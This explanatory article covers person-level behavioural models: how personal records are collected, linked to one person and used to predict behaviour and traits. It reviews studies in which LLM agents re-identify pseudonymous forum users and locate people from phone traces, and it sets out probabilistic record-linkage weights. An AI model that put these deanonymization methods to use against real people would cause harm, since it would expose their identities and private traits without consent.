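# Person-level behavioural models: how personal data become predictions about one person, and why such models are spreading

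## What a person-level behavioural model is

A person-level behavioural model is a machine-learning model that uses records of one person's life to predict that person's traits, choices or actions. The records may be purchases, searches, messages, speech recordings, journeys or lists of friends. The model may estimate someone's age, or the probability that they will repay a loan, click on a video or give a particular answer in a survey. Shops, advertisers, lenders and social media companies use these models, usually under other names, such as user modelling, profiling, scoring or personalisation.

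The idea of modelling individual users is older than the web. *User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) traces the term "user model" to the late 1970s, when the computer scientist Elaine Rich built Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian. Grundy assigned readers to stereotypes, suggested novels to match, and adjusted the stereotypes as readers reacted. By the end of the 1990s, online merchants were using customers' browsing and purchase histories to tailor offers to each of them. In the later 2010s, neural networks became the main method in the field.

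Lesaja and Palmer (2020), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Dangers of Neurocapitalism*, describe how a model converts unstructured data such as speech, browsing, social connections or text into numbers, then uses those numbers to classify, infer or predict. They write that machine learning began with models of whole populations, but that models "are becoming person-level almost at default", and that one model's output can serve as another's input. They support the claim that models are becoming person-level with examples (voices, faces, browsing habits, companions, places visited) but give no count of such models. People use "person-level" in at least three different ways, and how far the claim holds depends on which one is meant.

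The near equivalent in UK law is "profiling", which the UK's data protection regulation defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of someone, such as health, reliability, interests or movements (quoted in *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?*, guidance from the ICO, the British regulator). This covers more than machine learning, since it includes a rule that a clerk wrote by hand if a computer applies it.

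### The basic terms, on one invented person

Suppose that a woman called Nadia leaves five records with an online sports shop in one week:

- Monday, 21:04: she searches for "marathon plan".
- Monday, 21:09: she opens the page of a running shoe.
- Wednesday, 07:30: she buys energy gels for 12 euros.
- Friday, 22:15: she opens the shoe's page again.
- Sunday, 22:40: she puts the shoe in her basket and leaves without paying.

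The shop wants to predict whether Nadia will buy the shoe within seven days. Its software first computes *features*, numbers that summarise her records: 2 views of the shoe, 12 euros spent, and 80% of her events after nine in the evening. The *label* is the answer the model learns to predict, here 1 if the customer buys the shoe within seven days and 0 if not. Nadia has no label yet, but thousands of earlier customers do. *Training* adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs for those customers are close to their labels.

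One of the simplest methods is logistic regression, which the credit agency CRIF uses for its scores in Germany. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a starting value and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose training has produced a starting value of −3 and weights of 0.8 per view, 0.05 per euro and 0.5 for the evening share. Nadia's sum is −3 + 1.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = −0.4, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.4), or about 0.40. This probability is the *prediction*. If the model's probabilities are accurate, about 40 in 100 customers with Nadia's score will buy.

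An *embedding* is harder to interpret than a count such as "2 views". It is a list of numbers, produced by training in most systems, that summarises a person so that similar people lie close together. If Nadia's embedding is (0.9, 0.2), a customer at (0.8, 0.3) lies 0.14 away from her and one at (−0.5, 0.9) lies 1.57 away, so the shop may show her what the nearer customer bought. Greene and Shmueli (2019), in *How Personal Is Machine Learning Personalization?*, call this the metaphor of "the person as a feature vector" and warn that users of the numbers tend to forget the long series of reductions behind them. For example, the shop has no record of why Nadia left without paying.

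Three measures describe how good such a model is. Google's *Classification*, a lesson for programmers, defines *AUC* as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case (a buyer) above a randomly chosen negative one. Perfect ranking gives 1.0 and coin-flipping gives 0.5. To act on a ranking, the shop must choose a threshold, the score above which the model flags a customer as a likely buyer. If 50 of 1,000 customers will buy, and the model flags 80 people, 30 of them buyers, its *precision*, the share of flagged people who buy, is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. Its *recall*, the share of buyers it flags, is 30 out of 50, or 60%.

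Accuracy alone can be misleading here. The model is right about 930 of the 1,000 customers, but a model that never flags anyone would be right about 950 and still be useless. In a more extreme example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, an event happens on 25 days in a century, and a model that never predicts it is 99.93% accurate but has no predictive power. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A needless discount code costs the shop almost nothing, so the shop might flag everyone above 0.3, including Nadia, but a wrongly refused loan does the applicant considerable harm.

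### Three meanings of "person-level"

The sports shop uses one model for all its customers. The model takes Nadia's features and outputs a number about her, but its weights are the same for everybody. This is a *shared model fed one person's data*, and most commercial personalisation works this way. Greene and Shmueli point out that developers typically train such a model on other people's records, not those of the person they will score. They describe the 2019 version of Instagram's Explore page in these terms. Software derived an embedding for each user from the sequence of accounts the user had visited, looked up similar accounts, sampled 500 pieces of their content and cut these to 150 and then to 50. A neural network then predicted, for 25 pieces, whether the user would "like" or save them or ask to see fewer. Instagram's engineers decided how much each predicted action counted.

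In a stricter sense, a model is person-level when it has *parameters fitted to one person*. With large language models, developers usually do this by freezing the model and training a small add-on, called an adapter, on one user's data. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter for each of 150 German-speaking volunteers, using the text of web pages from that volunteer's Google history. They then measured how well each adapted model predicted pages it had not trained on. On the volunteer's own pages, the gain over the plain model was 0.380 nats per token (a nat is a unit of surprise on the natural-log scale, and a token is a fragment of a word), which was 0.107 more than the gain on other volunteers' pages. The adapter therefore learned something specific to the individual, but roughly 70% of the improvement also appeared on other people's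 pages.

A model can have parameters fitted to one person and still predict that person poorly. The same volunteers had also answered 36 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, and fitting helped less with these. After the researchers corrected for the model's bias towards generic wordings, the adapter matched the volunteers' answers no more often than the plain model did. It raised the average probability of those answers somewhat, mostly because it had learned more facts and the volunteers were often right. When a volunteer was wrong, the adapter gave that particular wrong answer a lower probability than the plain model did.

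"Shared" and "fitted" are better understood as two ends of a scale. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, compared adapters trained separately for different users (LoRA is the most common kind of adapter). In their comparison, 32 directions learned from some users, 0.8% of those available, captured between 54% and 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, while random directions captured less than 1%. The researchers then built a system that shares everything except eight numbers per user, against 4.19 million in the private adapters they compared it with, and it scored best on all 12 measures across six personalisation tasks. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) describes another intermediate design, in which one shared network reads a user's data and generates an adapter for that user without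 a separate training run.

The third usage is *simulation of one person*. A digital twin, as the term is used here, is a language model that receives data about a real person and must answer as that person would. Nadia's shop can get one number about one shoe, whereas a twin of Nadia would answer any question, including questions on which nobody has any record of her. Engineers can build a twin either by putting her data into a shared model's prompt or by fitting an adapter to her.

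### Records, accounts, profiles and audiences

Institutions kept models of people long before they made predictions about them. *Digital Voodoo Dolls* (Slavkovik, Stachl and colleagues, 2021) classifies these models by criteria that include who can create them and who can edit them. It calls the newest kind a "digital voodoo doll", a predictive model of one person that draws on data from many organisations.

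| Kind of model | Example | Who creates or deletes it | Who can edit it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity record | Passport | Institution | Person and institution together | Assigning rights and obligations |
| User account | Email account | Person | Person | Interaction |
| User profile | "25–35, English, left-handed" | Institution | Institution or person | Personalisation |
| Lookalike audience | Everyone who resembles a shop's past buyers | Institution | Institution or person | Targeted content |
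| Digital voodoo doll | Risk score built from several firms' data | No single institution | Nobody | Steering choices |

An identity record identifies Nadia and an account lets her log in, but neither predicts anything. A user profile may hold only what she typed in herself. If a company fills the empty fields by inference, though, it has used a person-level behavioural model. For a lookalike audience, an advertiser starts with a pattern, rather than a person, and looks for people who fit it. The audience describes a group, though a platform may well score each member with a person-level model to assemble it.

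Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently. Slavkovik and colleagues use "user model" for the list of characteristics a system tracks and "user profile" for one person's values for those characteristics, while Purificato and colleagues introduce the two terms as names for the same representation.

The entry "nobody" in the last row is a little too strong. Slavkovik and colleagues say that the institution which made a particular copy can alter or delete it, and European law gives people rights to correction and erasure. They argue more convincingly that a deleted profile can be rebuilt. Someone who deletes a Facebook account and goes on browsing will visit sites that carry Facebook's tracking code, and the company can soon assemble a new profile from those visits. Who controls a model is a separate question from how it works, however. The sports shop's model of Nadia is a person-level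 behavioural model even though one company holds it and can delete it at any time.

### Three hard cases

A credit score calculated from the postcode alone is best classed as a model of an area, which a lender then applies to a resident. Everyone in the street gets the same number, even though the address is a record about one person and the score is a prediction about that person. The model becomes person-level once some input can differ between two neighbours. Greene and Shmueli propose six criteria for how personal a score is. One of them, uniqueness, applies directly here, because it concerns what share of other people have the same inputs or the same result. The others are the use of personal data, accuracy, respect for the person's say over their public self, whether the score rests on reasons the person would recognise, and the moral weight of the setting. German law draws a similar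 line. Section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, in the translation that activeMind.legal publishes, allows a credit score to be used only if data other than the address went into it. CRIF states that it calculates no score where it has only an address.

Voice unlocking on a phone checks whether the speaker is the same person as before. It doesn't predict a trait, a choice or an action, so it isn't a person-level behavioural model. Lesaja and Palmer count models of a user's voice, face or fingerprint among their personalised models, and these are personal in the sense that they must fit one person and reject everyone else. Slavkovik and colleagues group biometrics with passports, as identifying models, which is the better classification when defining behavioural models. The classification depends on a model's output rather than its data, so software that estimated the speaker's age or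 mood from the same recording would be a person-level behavioural model.

**An embedding stored without a name.** Suppose the shop deletes Nadia's name and keeps only "customer 48113: (0.9, 0.2)". The two numbers predict nothing until another model uses them, so strictly they are a component of a person-level model. Deleting the name changes very little, because the shop only needs to recognise her phone to choose what to show on it. Under European law the numbers may still be personal data, since the definition covers anyone "identifiable". Greene and Shmueli note that even harmless measurements qualify if together they are unusual enough to single someone out. Slavkovik and colleagues add that companies have a commercial motive for removing names, because they can trade "anonymised" location data more freely and with fewer legal duties, even when a buyer could easily link the data back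 to a person.

### The "statistical individual"

One philosophical objection to calling any of this a model of a person is that machine-learning models represent only a "statistical individual", as Bjerring and Busch (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and identity*. A model places a loan applicant in a reference class, the people who share his combination of input values, and attributes to him whatever tends to be true of that class. If the bank refuses him a loan because the model predicts that he will default, only a correlation connects him to that future defaulter. People ordinarily connect themselves to their future selves through a living body, memories and intentions, or a life story. Bjerring and Busch imagine an applicant whose overdrafts taught him to handle money. The model counts the overdrafts against him, even though in his own life story they are the reason he will now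 repay.

A model's inputs can also differ from the details people would use to describe their own lives. ASTA, an algorithm since withdrawn, estimated the risk of long-term unemployment for jobless people in Denmark from 50 inputs, including whether the person lived in an apartment, the longitude of the home, the usual hour of meetings at the job centre and the number of social workers on the case. As a rough test of such properties, Bjerring and Busch suggest asking whether the person would mention them in the relevant chapter of an autobiography. Few people would mention the longitude of their home when writing about their career.

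This account correctly describes how shared models work. It also partly applies to fitted models, because much of a personal adapter turns out to be shared between people. Bjerring and Busch grant that more features make the reference class narrower, but a class that contained only Nadia would hold no past cases to learn from. The account also has practical support. In a 2026 parliamentary question, members of the Bundestag cited reports that the credit agency SCHUFA's new scoring system can change people's ratings even though their payment behaviour has not visibly changed.

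A prediction based on data about other people can still be about one person, just as a doctor's prognosis for a patient rests on what happened to similar patients. Bjerring and Busch accept that predictions can be very accurate and that they affect "actual people". *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*, a paper by the German consumer federation vzbv, reports that people with poor credit scores get no credit or mobile phone contract, pay more for energy or cannot buy on account online. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the European Union's highest court held that where a lender draws strongly on a probability that an agency has calculated automatically, the calculation is itself an automated decision about the individual.

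## Where the data come from and how they are joined to one person

The sports shop predicted Nadia's next purchase from five records it had collected itself. Many companies want to know more about their customers than their own records show, so they obtain records from elsewhere and then have to decide which ones are about Nadia. An error in that decision carries over into the prediction.

### Platforms, trackers and auctions

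Services that people log in to have the most orderly records. A social network, a video site or an online shop can file every search, click, view and purchase under one account number, whichever device the person uses. Slavkovik and colleagues also mention more detailed traces, such as how people type and when they turn the page on an e-reader. The large platforms generally keep these logs and sell advertisers access to the people their models select.

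Platforms also collect data on other companies' sites. A shop that wants to know whether its advertisements work adds a few lines of the platform's code to its pages. When Nadia opens the shoe's page, her browser runs the code and sends the platform the page's address, the time and an identifier. The identifier typically comes from a cookie, a small file that the browser stores and returns on later visits. The platform can follow Nadia across every site that carries its code, while each shop sees only its own visitors. Meta already used data from other businesses to choose advertisements. In June 2026 it announced that it would also use these data to arrange people's feeds and personalise its chatbot's answers, as Gangwar reported in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (2026). Users can switch this personalisation off, but Meta will still collect the data.

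Advertising auctions spread data more widely. While a page loads, the site's software sends an advertising exchange a description of the empty space and of the visitor, which may include a cookie or phone identifier, the type of device, the page and a rough location. The exchange forwards the description to many potential buyers. Each buyer's software estimates how much showing this visitor an advertisement is worth and makes a bid, and the winner's advertisement appears a fraction of a second later. Buyers that lose the auction still receive the description. As early as 2014, Zuiderveen Borgesius described, in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, firms that added location and offline records to browsing profiles and auctioned the information almost in real time.

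### Brokers, phones, payments and voices

Data brokers collect and sell records about people, most of whom are not their customers. Location data is one of their main products. Many apps ask for a phone's position, and some of the coordinates end up with brokers, who package them into datasets. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) mentions one dataset, documented by journalists, that held more than 50 billion positions from 12 million American smartphones over a few months, an average of more than 4,000 per phone. Before selling such data, brokers usually remove only direct identifiers, such as names, and leave the movements at full resolution.

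Software can also use a phone's other sensors to add context to its location. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of software that combines location with background noise to conclude that the owner is in a café. Apps can also log calls, music, typing and the use of other apps. The app's developer or the maker of the phone's operating system holds these records first, and the developer may share them with advertising or analytics companies whose code is in the app.

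Payment records are split between several holders. When Nadia pays by card, her bank, the card network and the shop's bank learn the amount, the time and the name of the shop, but generally not what she bought. The shop knows what she bought but may not know who she is. If she uses a loyalty card, she identifies herself at the till in return for a discount. The shop can then add the purchase to her profile or use it to find her on an advertising platform.

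Voice recordings usually belong to whoever runs the service. When a typical voice assistant detects its wake phrase, it sends the recording to the provider's servers, which turn it into text. Call centres also record customers, and some pass the recordings to outside firms for transcription or analysis. Besides the speaker's words, a recording captures their pitch, pace and accent, which a transcript loses.

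### Conversations with AI assistants

Chat logs are a newer and unusually personal source. Providers use them to train models, study behaviour and target advertising, as Pham, Sheils and colleagues note in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026). Full access often requires an account tied to the user's real identity, so the provider seldom has to work out who is typing.

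Companies differ in how they use chats for advertising. In early December 2026, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot showed advertisements in the chat, and Google showed them in its search engine's AI answers, while the Gemini app, Claude and Perplexity had none (Zoltan, *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, 2026). In August 2026, OpenAI was choosing ChatGPT's advertisements from the topic of the current conversation and not from past chats (Pogorelec, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, 2026), which requires no lasting profile of the user. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its assistant to choose the advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram (Proton, *Meta is using private AI chats for ads*, 2025), which adds to a lasting profile of each user.

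Some AI chat services also share data from users' conversations with other companies. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) analysed the websites and mobile apps of nine such services. Several sent conversation titles, prompts or screenshots to third parties, often with a persistent identifier for the user. Some did not restrict access to conversation links, so a tracker that received a link could read the whole conversation. Rijo (2026) reports in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* that 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active after the researchers rejected cookies.

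### Chat logs as an asset: the sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people hold role-playing conversations with invented characters, sometimes for months. It stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). After filing for bankruptcy in the United States on 12 October 2026, the company offered its models, its training datasets and its users' private conversations for sale or licence, as Jones reports in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (2026).

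The archive of private Character.AI chats proposed for auction covers more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. These figures come from the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), which announced that 42 attorneys general had objected to the plan. Some users had confided in characters posing as therapists or physicians. A buyer would get each chat linked to the user's profile and IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and, for people the company had flagged, to the company's risk score.

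The dispute was over whether such data may be transferred without the users' agreement. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, but it had also told users in that policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." A Justice Department official, 39 states and Washington, D.C., asked for an independent privacy ombudsman, but the judge only encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

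Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day before Character.AI selected it, made the opening bid of $10 million. As Harrison Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026), the judge accepted it as the opening bidder on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it, which turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The signed contract, which Rijo examined in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026), required a court order allowing the chats to move without further consent. Character.AI's assurances about consent and age checks would lapse at closing, and the buyer made no commitments on privacy or safety after that date. The attorneys general objected that the buyer could ignore deletion requests and resell the data.

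The same bidder won the auction. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company put the bid at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". Cash makes up $24.7 million of that, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney offered another $20 million for assets that include a non-exclusive licence to some of the intellectual property. Character.AI denies that the winning bidder is a data buyer, because the bidder will run the platform and users will keep their characters and histories. It also says no data from under-18 accounts will transfer. Both sales still need approval from the court, which scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

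The company's description and the states' objection are compatible, because the chats do move as part of a working service and the opening contract did not limit what the owner might do with them later. The price is a poor guide to what chat logs are worth, because it also covers the brand, the apps and the models. Even if the whole price had been for the conversations, it would have come to only about $1.70 for each adult American account.

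### Exact matching

*Identity resolution* means deciding which records from different devices, accounts or databases belong to the same person. It is easiest when two databases hold the same identifier. Suppose the shop knows Nadia's email address and wants to show her the shoe on a social network where she registered with that address. The shop uses a fixed formula to convert the address into a string of characters called a *hash*. The social network applies the same formula to its own users' addresses and looks for an identical string. Neither company has to send the other its list in readable form.

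Hashing doesn't make the data anonymous, because anyone who already has Nadia's address can compute the same string, which is how the matching works. OpenAI lets advertisers upload email addresses and phone numbers, either raw or hashed, or raw Android advertising identifiers, and checks them against ChatGPT's users. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) recounts how 404 Media found this by running its own advertisements. An advertiser can target a list only if at least 25,000 people on it match, and it can't see which ones did. OpenAI told 404 Media that it usually deletes the uploaded files within 24 hours.

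Exact matching makes few false links, but it misses many true ones. If Nadia gave the shop her personal email address and the social network her work address, the two hashes differ and her records stay unlinked. False links occur, for example, when a couple shares an email account and the shop treats them as one customer.

### Probabilistic matching

Where no shared identifier exists, a program can weigh up several weaker clues. The standard method goes back to a 1969 paper by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter. For each field, such as the surname, it uses two probabilities. The first, *m*, is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move, marry and mistype. The second, *u*, is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to two different people. The match weight of a field is

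- log₂(*m*/*u*) if the field agrees, and
- log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)) if it differs.

Each point doubles the odds that the records belong together. Rare values should get the largest weights, because strangers seldom share them. A program can estimate *u* from how common each value is, and *m* from known matches.

Suppose the shop gets the entry list of a city marathon and compares one entry with its record of Nadia. All the values are invented.

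| Field | Shop's record | Marathon entry | *m* | *u* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | Berger | Berger | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.89 |
| First name | Nadia | Nadja | 0.90 | 0.01 | −3.31 |
| Date of birth | 14 March 1991 | 14 March 1991 | 0.95 | 0.00005 | +14.21 |
| Postcode | 50667 | 50823 | 0.80 | 0.001 | −2.32 |

The weights add up to 18.47, so the evidence multiplies the odds of a match by about 360,000. The probability of a match also depends on how likely one was before the records were compared. If each list holds 100,000 people and 10,000 of them are on both, there are ten billion possible pairs and only one in a million is a true match. On the same logarithmic scale, that is a starting value of −19.93. Adding the weights to it gives −1.46, a probability of about 27%. Around 500 of the ten billion pairs will be strangers who share a surname and a date of birth by chance. If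 Nadia had not moved house, the postcode would have added 9.64 instead of subtracting 2.32, and the probability would have been 99.9%.

Fellegi and Sunter proposed two thresholds. The program links pairs that score above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and leaves the rest for a person to check. The simple sum assumes that the fields are independent, which is often false within families. A twin sister living at Nadia's address would share her surname, birth date and postcode but not her first name. The twin's record would score exactly as high as Nadia's own misspelt record would if Nadia had not moved.

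### Stable logins and fragmented identities

On the open web, the fields include IP addresses, device types, language settings and times of use. Two browsers that appear on the same home connection every evening may belong to one person or to two people who live together. Pham and colleagues had to use such evidence to group a public collection of chats, treating each combination of a scrambled IP address and two browser settings as one user. They note that the same person may appear as several users after changing device or connection.

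A login avoids most of this trouble, since Nadia keeps the same account number on her phone and laptop for years. A cookie belongs to one browser and disappears when she deletes it. With all five records, the shop's model gave Nadia a probability of 0.40 of buying the shoe. If she had made Friday's visit on another laptop without logging in, the shop would count one view instead of two for her, and the probability would fall to 0.23. It would also treat Friday's visitor as a second person, with a probability of buying of 0.15. Neither probability reaches the threshold of 0.3 for a discount code, although Nadia's does when all five records are joined. Platforms with logins therefore have an advantage that better algorithms only partly make up for, and advertisers have built special models for fragmented histories.

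### Why a few details are enough

A few ordinary details can single out one person in a dataset without names. At the start of the 2000s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, date of birth and gender together could single out 87% of the US population. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If a postcode area had 10,000 residents, spread evenly over 80 years of birth dates and two genders, there would be 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and gender. A given resident would have about an 84% chance of sharing theirs with nobody.

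Movements are just as distinctive. Thees and colleagues recount that in 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and co-workers found that four combinations of place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in the mobile phone records of 1.5 million. A later study of country-scale data still found up to 93%. Both figures measure how many people can be distinguished from everyone else in the data. Putting a name to one of these records also requires knowing where a named person was at four moments.

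Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 how that second step could work. Netflix had released film ratings without customers' names for a prize competition, and the two researchers linked some of these ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method compared the films rated in two records, the number of stars given and the dates, and gave more weight to obscure films than to popular ones. Fellegi and Sunter's weights follow the same principle, since agreement on something rare counts for more.

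Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the exercise with AI agents, language models that can carry out a task in many steps. They drew 1,000 users from the tidy Netflix data and gave the agent a few of one user's ratings, with errors added to the stars and the dates. From two ratings, an agent based on GPT-5 found the right user in 79.2% of cases, compared with 56.0% for the 2008 method. With eight ratings the two were almost level, at 99.0% and 98.3%. A second agent, based on Claude 4.5, did slightly worse than the 2008 method from two ratings.

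### Identifying people from what they write

Language models make a much larger difference for ordinary text, which the older methods could hardly use. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether a model could connect pseudonymous accounts with real people.

In their first experiment, the researchers studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their profiles on the professional network LinkedIn. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent with web access to find the person. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent did less well on Reddit, a large discussion site, where it found 13 of 25 academics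 and 9 of 36 people who had posted about their careers.

The second experiment was larger and allowed the researchers to measure each part of the method. They started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The method has four stages:

1. *Extracting.* A language model reads a user's posts and summarises what they reveal about the person, such as jobs, places and interests.
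2. *Searching.* The program turns each summary into an embedding and finds the 100 accounts whose embeddings lie closest to that of the LinkedIn profile.
3. *Reasoning.* A language model compares the candidates in detail and chooses the most likely one, or none. A stronger model then checks the choice.
4. *Calibrating.* The program attaches a confidence score to each proposed match and reports only those above a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer matches and fewer mistakes.

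The results show each method's recall for the 987 people at two levels of precision.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted version of the Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extracting and searching | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full method correctly identified about 445 people and made four or five mistakes. Reasoning contributed most of the gain at that level, because the search narrows down the candidates well but often ranks the right account below a similar one. But the jump from 0.1% to 45.1% partly reflects a weak baseline. The older method needs structured data, so the researchers had to reduce each person to a list of 332 possible attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages, which leaves out much of what people reveal in their posts.

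People who have written more are much easier to match. In a test on Reddit, Lermen and colleagues split the activity of 9,781 film fans into two artificial profiles each and tried to match the halves from film reviews alone. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the users whose halves had a single film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. The number of candidates matters less. In the LinkedIn experiment, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that it would be about 45% with a million, though nobody has tested the method at that scale.

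Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their Hacker News profiles were easier to identify than most. They could only score an answer if they already knew who the person was, so they chose people who had publicly linked their profile to their identity. Such people probably cared little about anonymity and wrote more freely about their work than people with something to hide, and removing direct identifiers does not correct for this. In the Reddit test, the two halves of one account are also more alike than a person's official and secret accounts would be. The recall figures are therefore likely to be too high for the average pseudonymous user. The researchers argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over better, because a well-calibrated method should not produce guesses on weaker evidence for people outside the sample.

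Precision also depends on how often the person sought is in the candidate pool, and in the main LinkedIn test everyone was. Suppose a method correctly names half of the people in the pool, names the wrong person for another 1% of them, and names someone for 1% of the people outside it. If everyone is in the pool, 98% of its answers are right, but if only one person in a hundred is, 33% are right, for the same reason that Nadia's match weight of 18.47 was not enough. A stricter threshold can restore precision but lowers recall. When Lermen and colleagues simulated a Reddit case in which only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method still identified about 9% of the people who had one, at 90% precision.

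Agents can also identify people from location traces. Thees and colleagues asked 43 volunteers in Switzerland for their home and work addresses and simulated three weeks of phone positions around them. Their agents used the times of day to infer where each person lived and worked, then searched public sources for someone who matched both places. They named 19 people, 18 of them correctly, at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes each. In a comparable 2007 study, researchers using a simple address directory named about 5% of 172 drivers. The 43 volunteers were fairly easy to find, since 33 were named on a company website and about half lived in single-household buildings.

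The evidence is more mixed for chats with AI assistants. Pham and colleagues tested whether a provider could recognise its own users when they switched to a service that hides who is sending the prompts. They compared the embeddings of anonymous conversations with those of earlier conversations whose authors they knew. They correctly identified at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers who used coding assistants, but for at most 10% of 500 to 1,500 users of general chats. In both groups, they set the threshold so that the method also wrongly matched up to 10% of people with no earlier conversations, so a match in general chats is weak evidence by itself. The programmers had stable usernames, whereas the general chat users had only a mix of IP addresses and browser settings to identify them. This difference and the smaller number of programmers may each explain part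 of the gap. Using software to remove personal details from the prompts and disguise the writing style made almost no difference.

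## Inferring traits from likes, text and speech

Once a company has linked enough records to one person, it can try to use them to predict traits the person has not stated, such as age, income or personality. This is called *trait inference*. Until recently, it required data on a large group of people whose traits the modellers already knew. Language models can do it from text without such a group, though modellers still need people with known traits to check how often the predictions are right.

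### The supervised recipe

The older method works like the sports shop's prediction of purchases, except that the label is a trait. Suppose the shop wants to estimate the ages of customers who never gave their age. It fits a model to data from customers who entered their age when they registered, using their ages as labels and features such as the share of purchases in each product category. It then feeds Nadia's features into the model to estimate her age.

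Modellers test the predictions by holding back some labelled customers during training and comparing those customers' predicted and stated ages. This test covers only people who stated their age. If older customers tend to leave the box empty, the model may do worse on the people whose ages the shop wants to predict.

### Facebook Likes as data

The best-known example of the recipe is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), which used the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. Facebook users clicked Like to endorse a page, a band, a product or a friend's post, and at the time Likes were public by default. The volunteers had installed a Facebook application called myPersonality, which offered psychological tests and collected their profiles and Likes.

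The researchers arranged the data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. Each cell held 1 if the person had clicked that Like and 0 if not, and only about 0.3% held a 1. A regression on the raw table would have needed a weight for every Like. Only 1,350 volunteers had taken the intelligence test, so a model with that many weights could have reproduced all their scores by coincidence and failed to predict the scores of new people.

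The researchers therefore compressed the table with *singular value decomposition*, a method for finding groups of Likes that tend to occur together. An invented table with five people shows how it works.

| | Marathons | Running shoes | Baking | Sourdough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carl | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dora | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

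The method writes the table *M* as a product of three matrices, *M* = *UΣV*ᵀ. Each column of *V* is a *component*, a set of weights on the Likes. *Σ* holds a number for how much of the table each component accounts for, and *UΣ* holds each person's score on each component. Here the largest component gives a weight of 0.79 to marathons, 0.62 to running shoes and 0 to the rest. The second gives 0.71 each to baking and sourdough. Nadia's scores are (0.79, 0), Ana's and Ben's are (1.40, 0), and Carl's and Dora's are (0, 1.41). These two scores keep most of the information in the four Likes, and they place Nadia near the other runners even though she shares only one Like with them.

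The last step is an ordinary regression on the scores. If training produced the formula age = 40 − 8 × (first score) + 10 × (second score), the model would predict that Nadia is about 34 and Carl is 54. Kosinski and colleagues kept the 100 largest components, or 30 for traits with few labels. They used linear regression for quantities such as age and logistic regression for traits with two values. To test the models, they split the volunteers into ten parts, trained on nine, predicted the traits of those in the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

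### What the Likes predicted

The labels came from several sources and varied in quality. The researchers reported the AUC for two-valued traits and the correlation *r* between predicted and actual values for numerical ones. An *r* of 0 means the prediction is useless, and 1 means it is perfect.

| Trait | Source of the label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | Researchers looked at profile pictures | AUC 0.95 |
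| Gender | Facebook profile | AUC 0.93 |
| Gay or straight (men) | "Interested in" field of the profile | AUC 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | Facebook profile | AUC 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | Facebook profile | AUC 0.82 |
| Gay or straight (women) | "Interested in" field of the profile | AUC 0.75 |
| Parents together until the user was 21 | Survey | AUC 0.60 |
| Age | Facebook profile | *r* = 0.75 |
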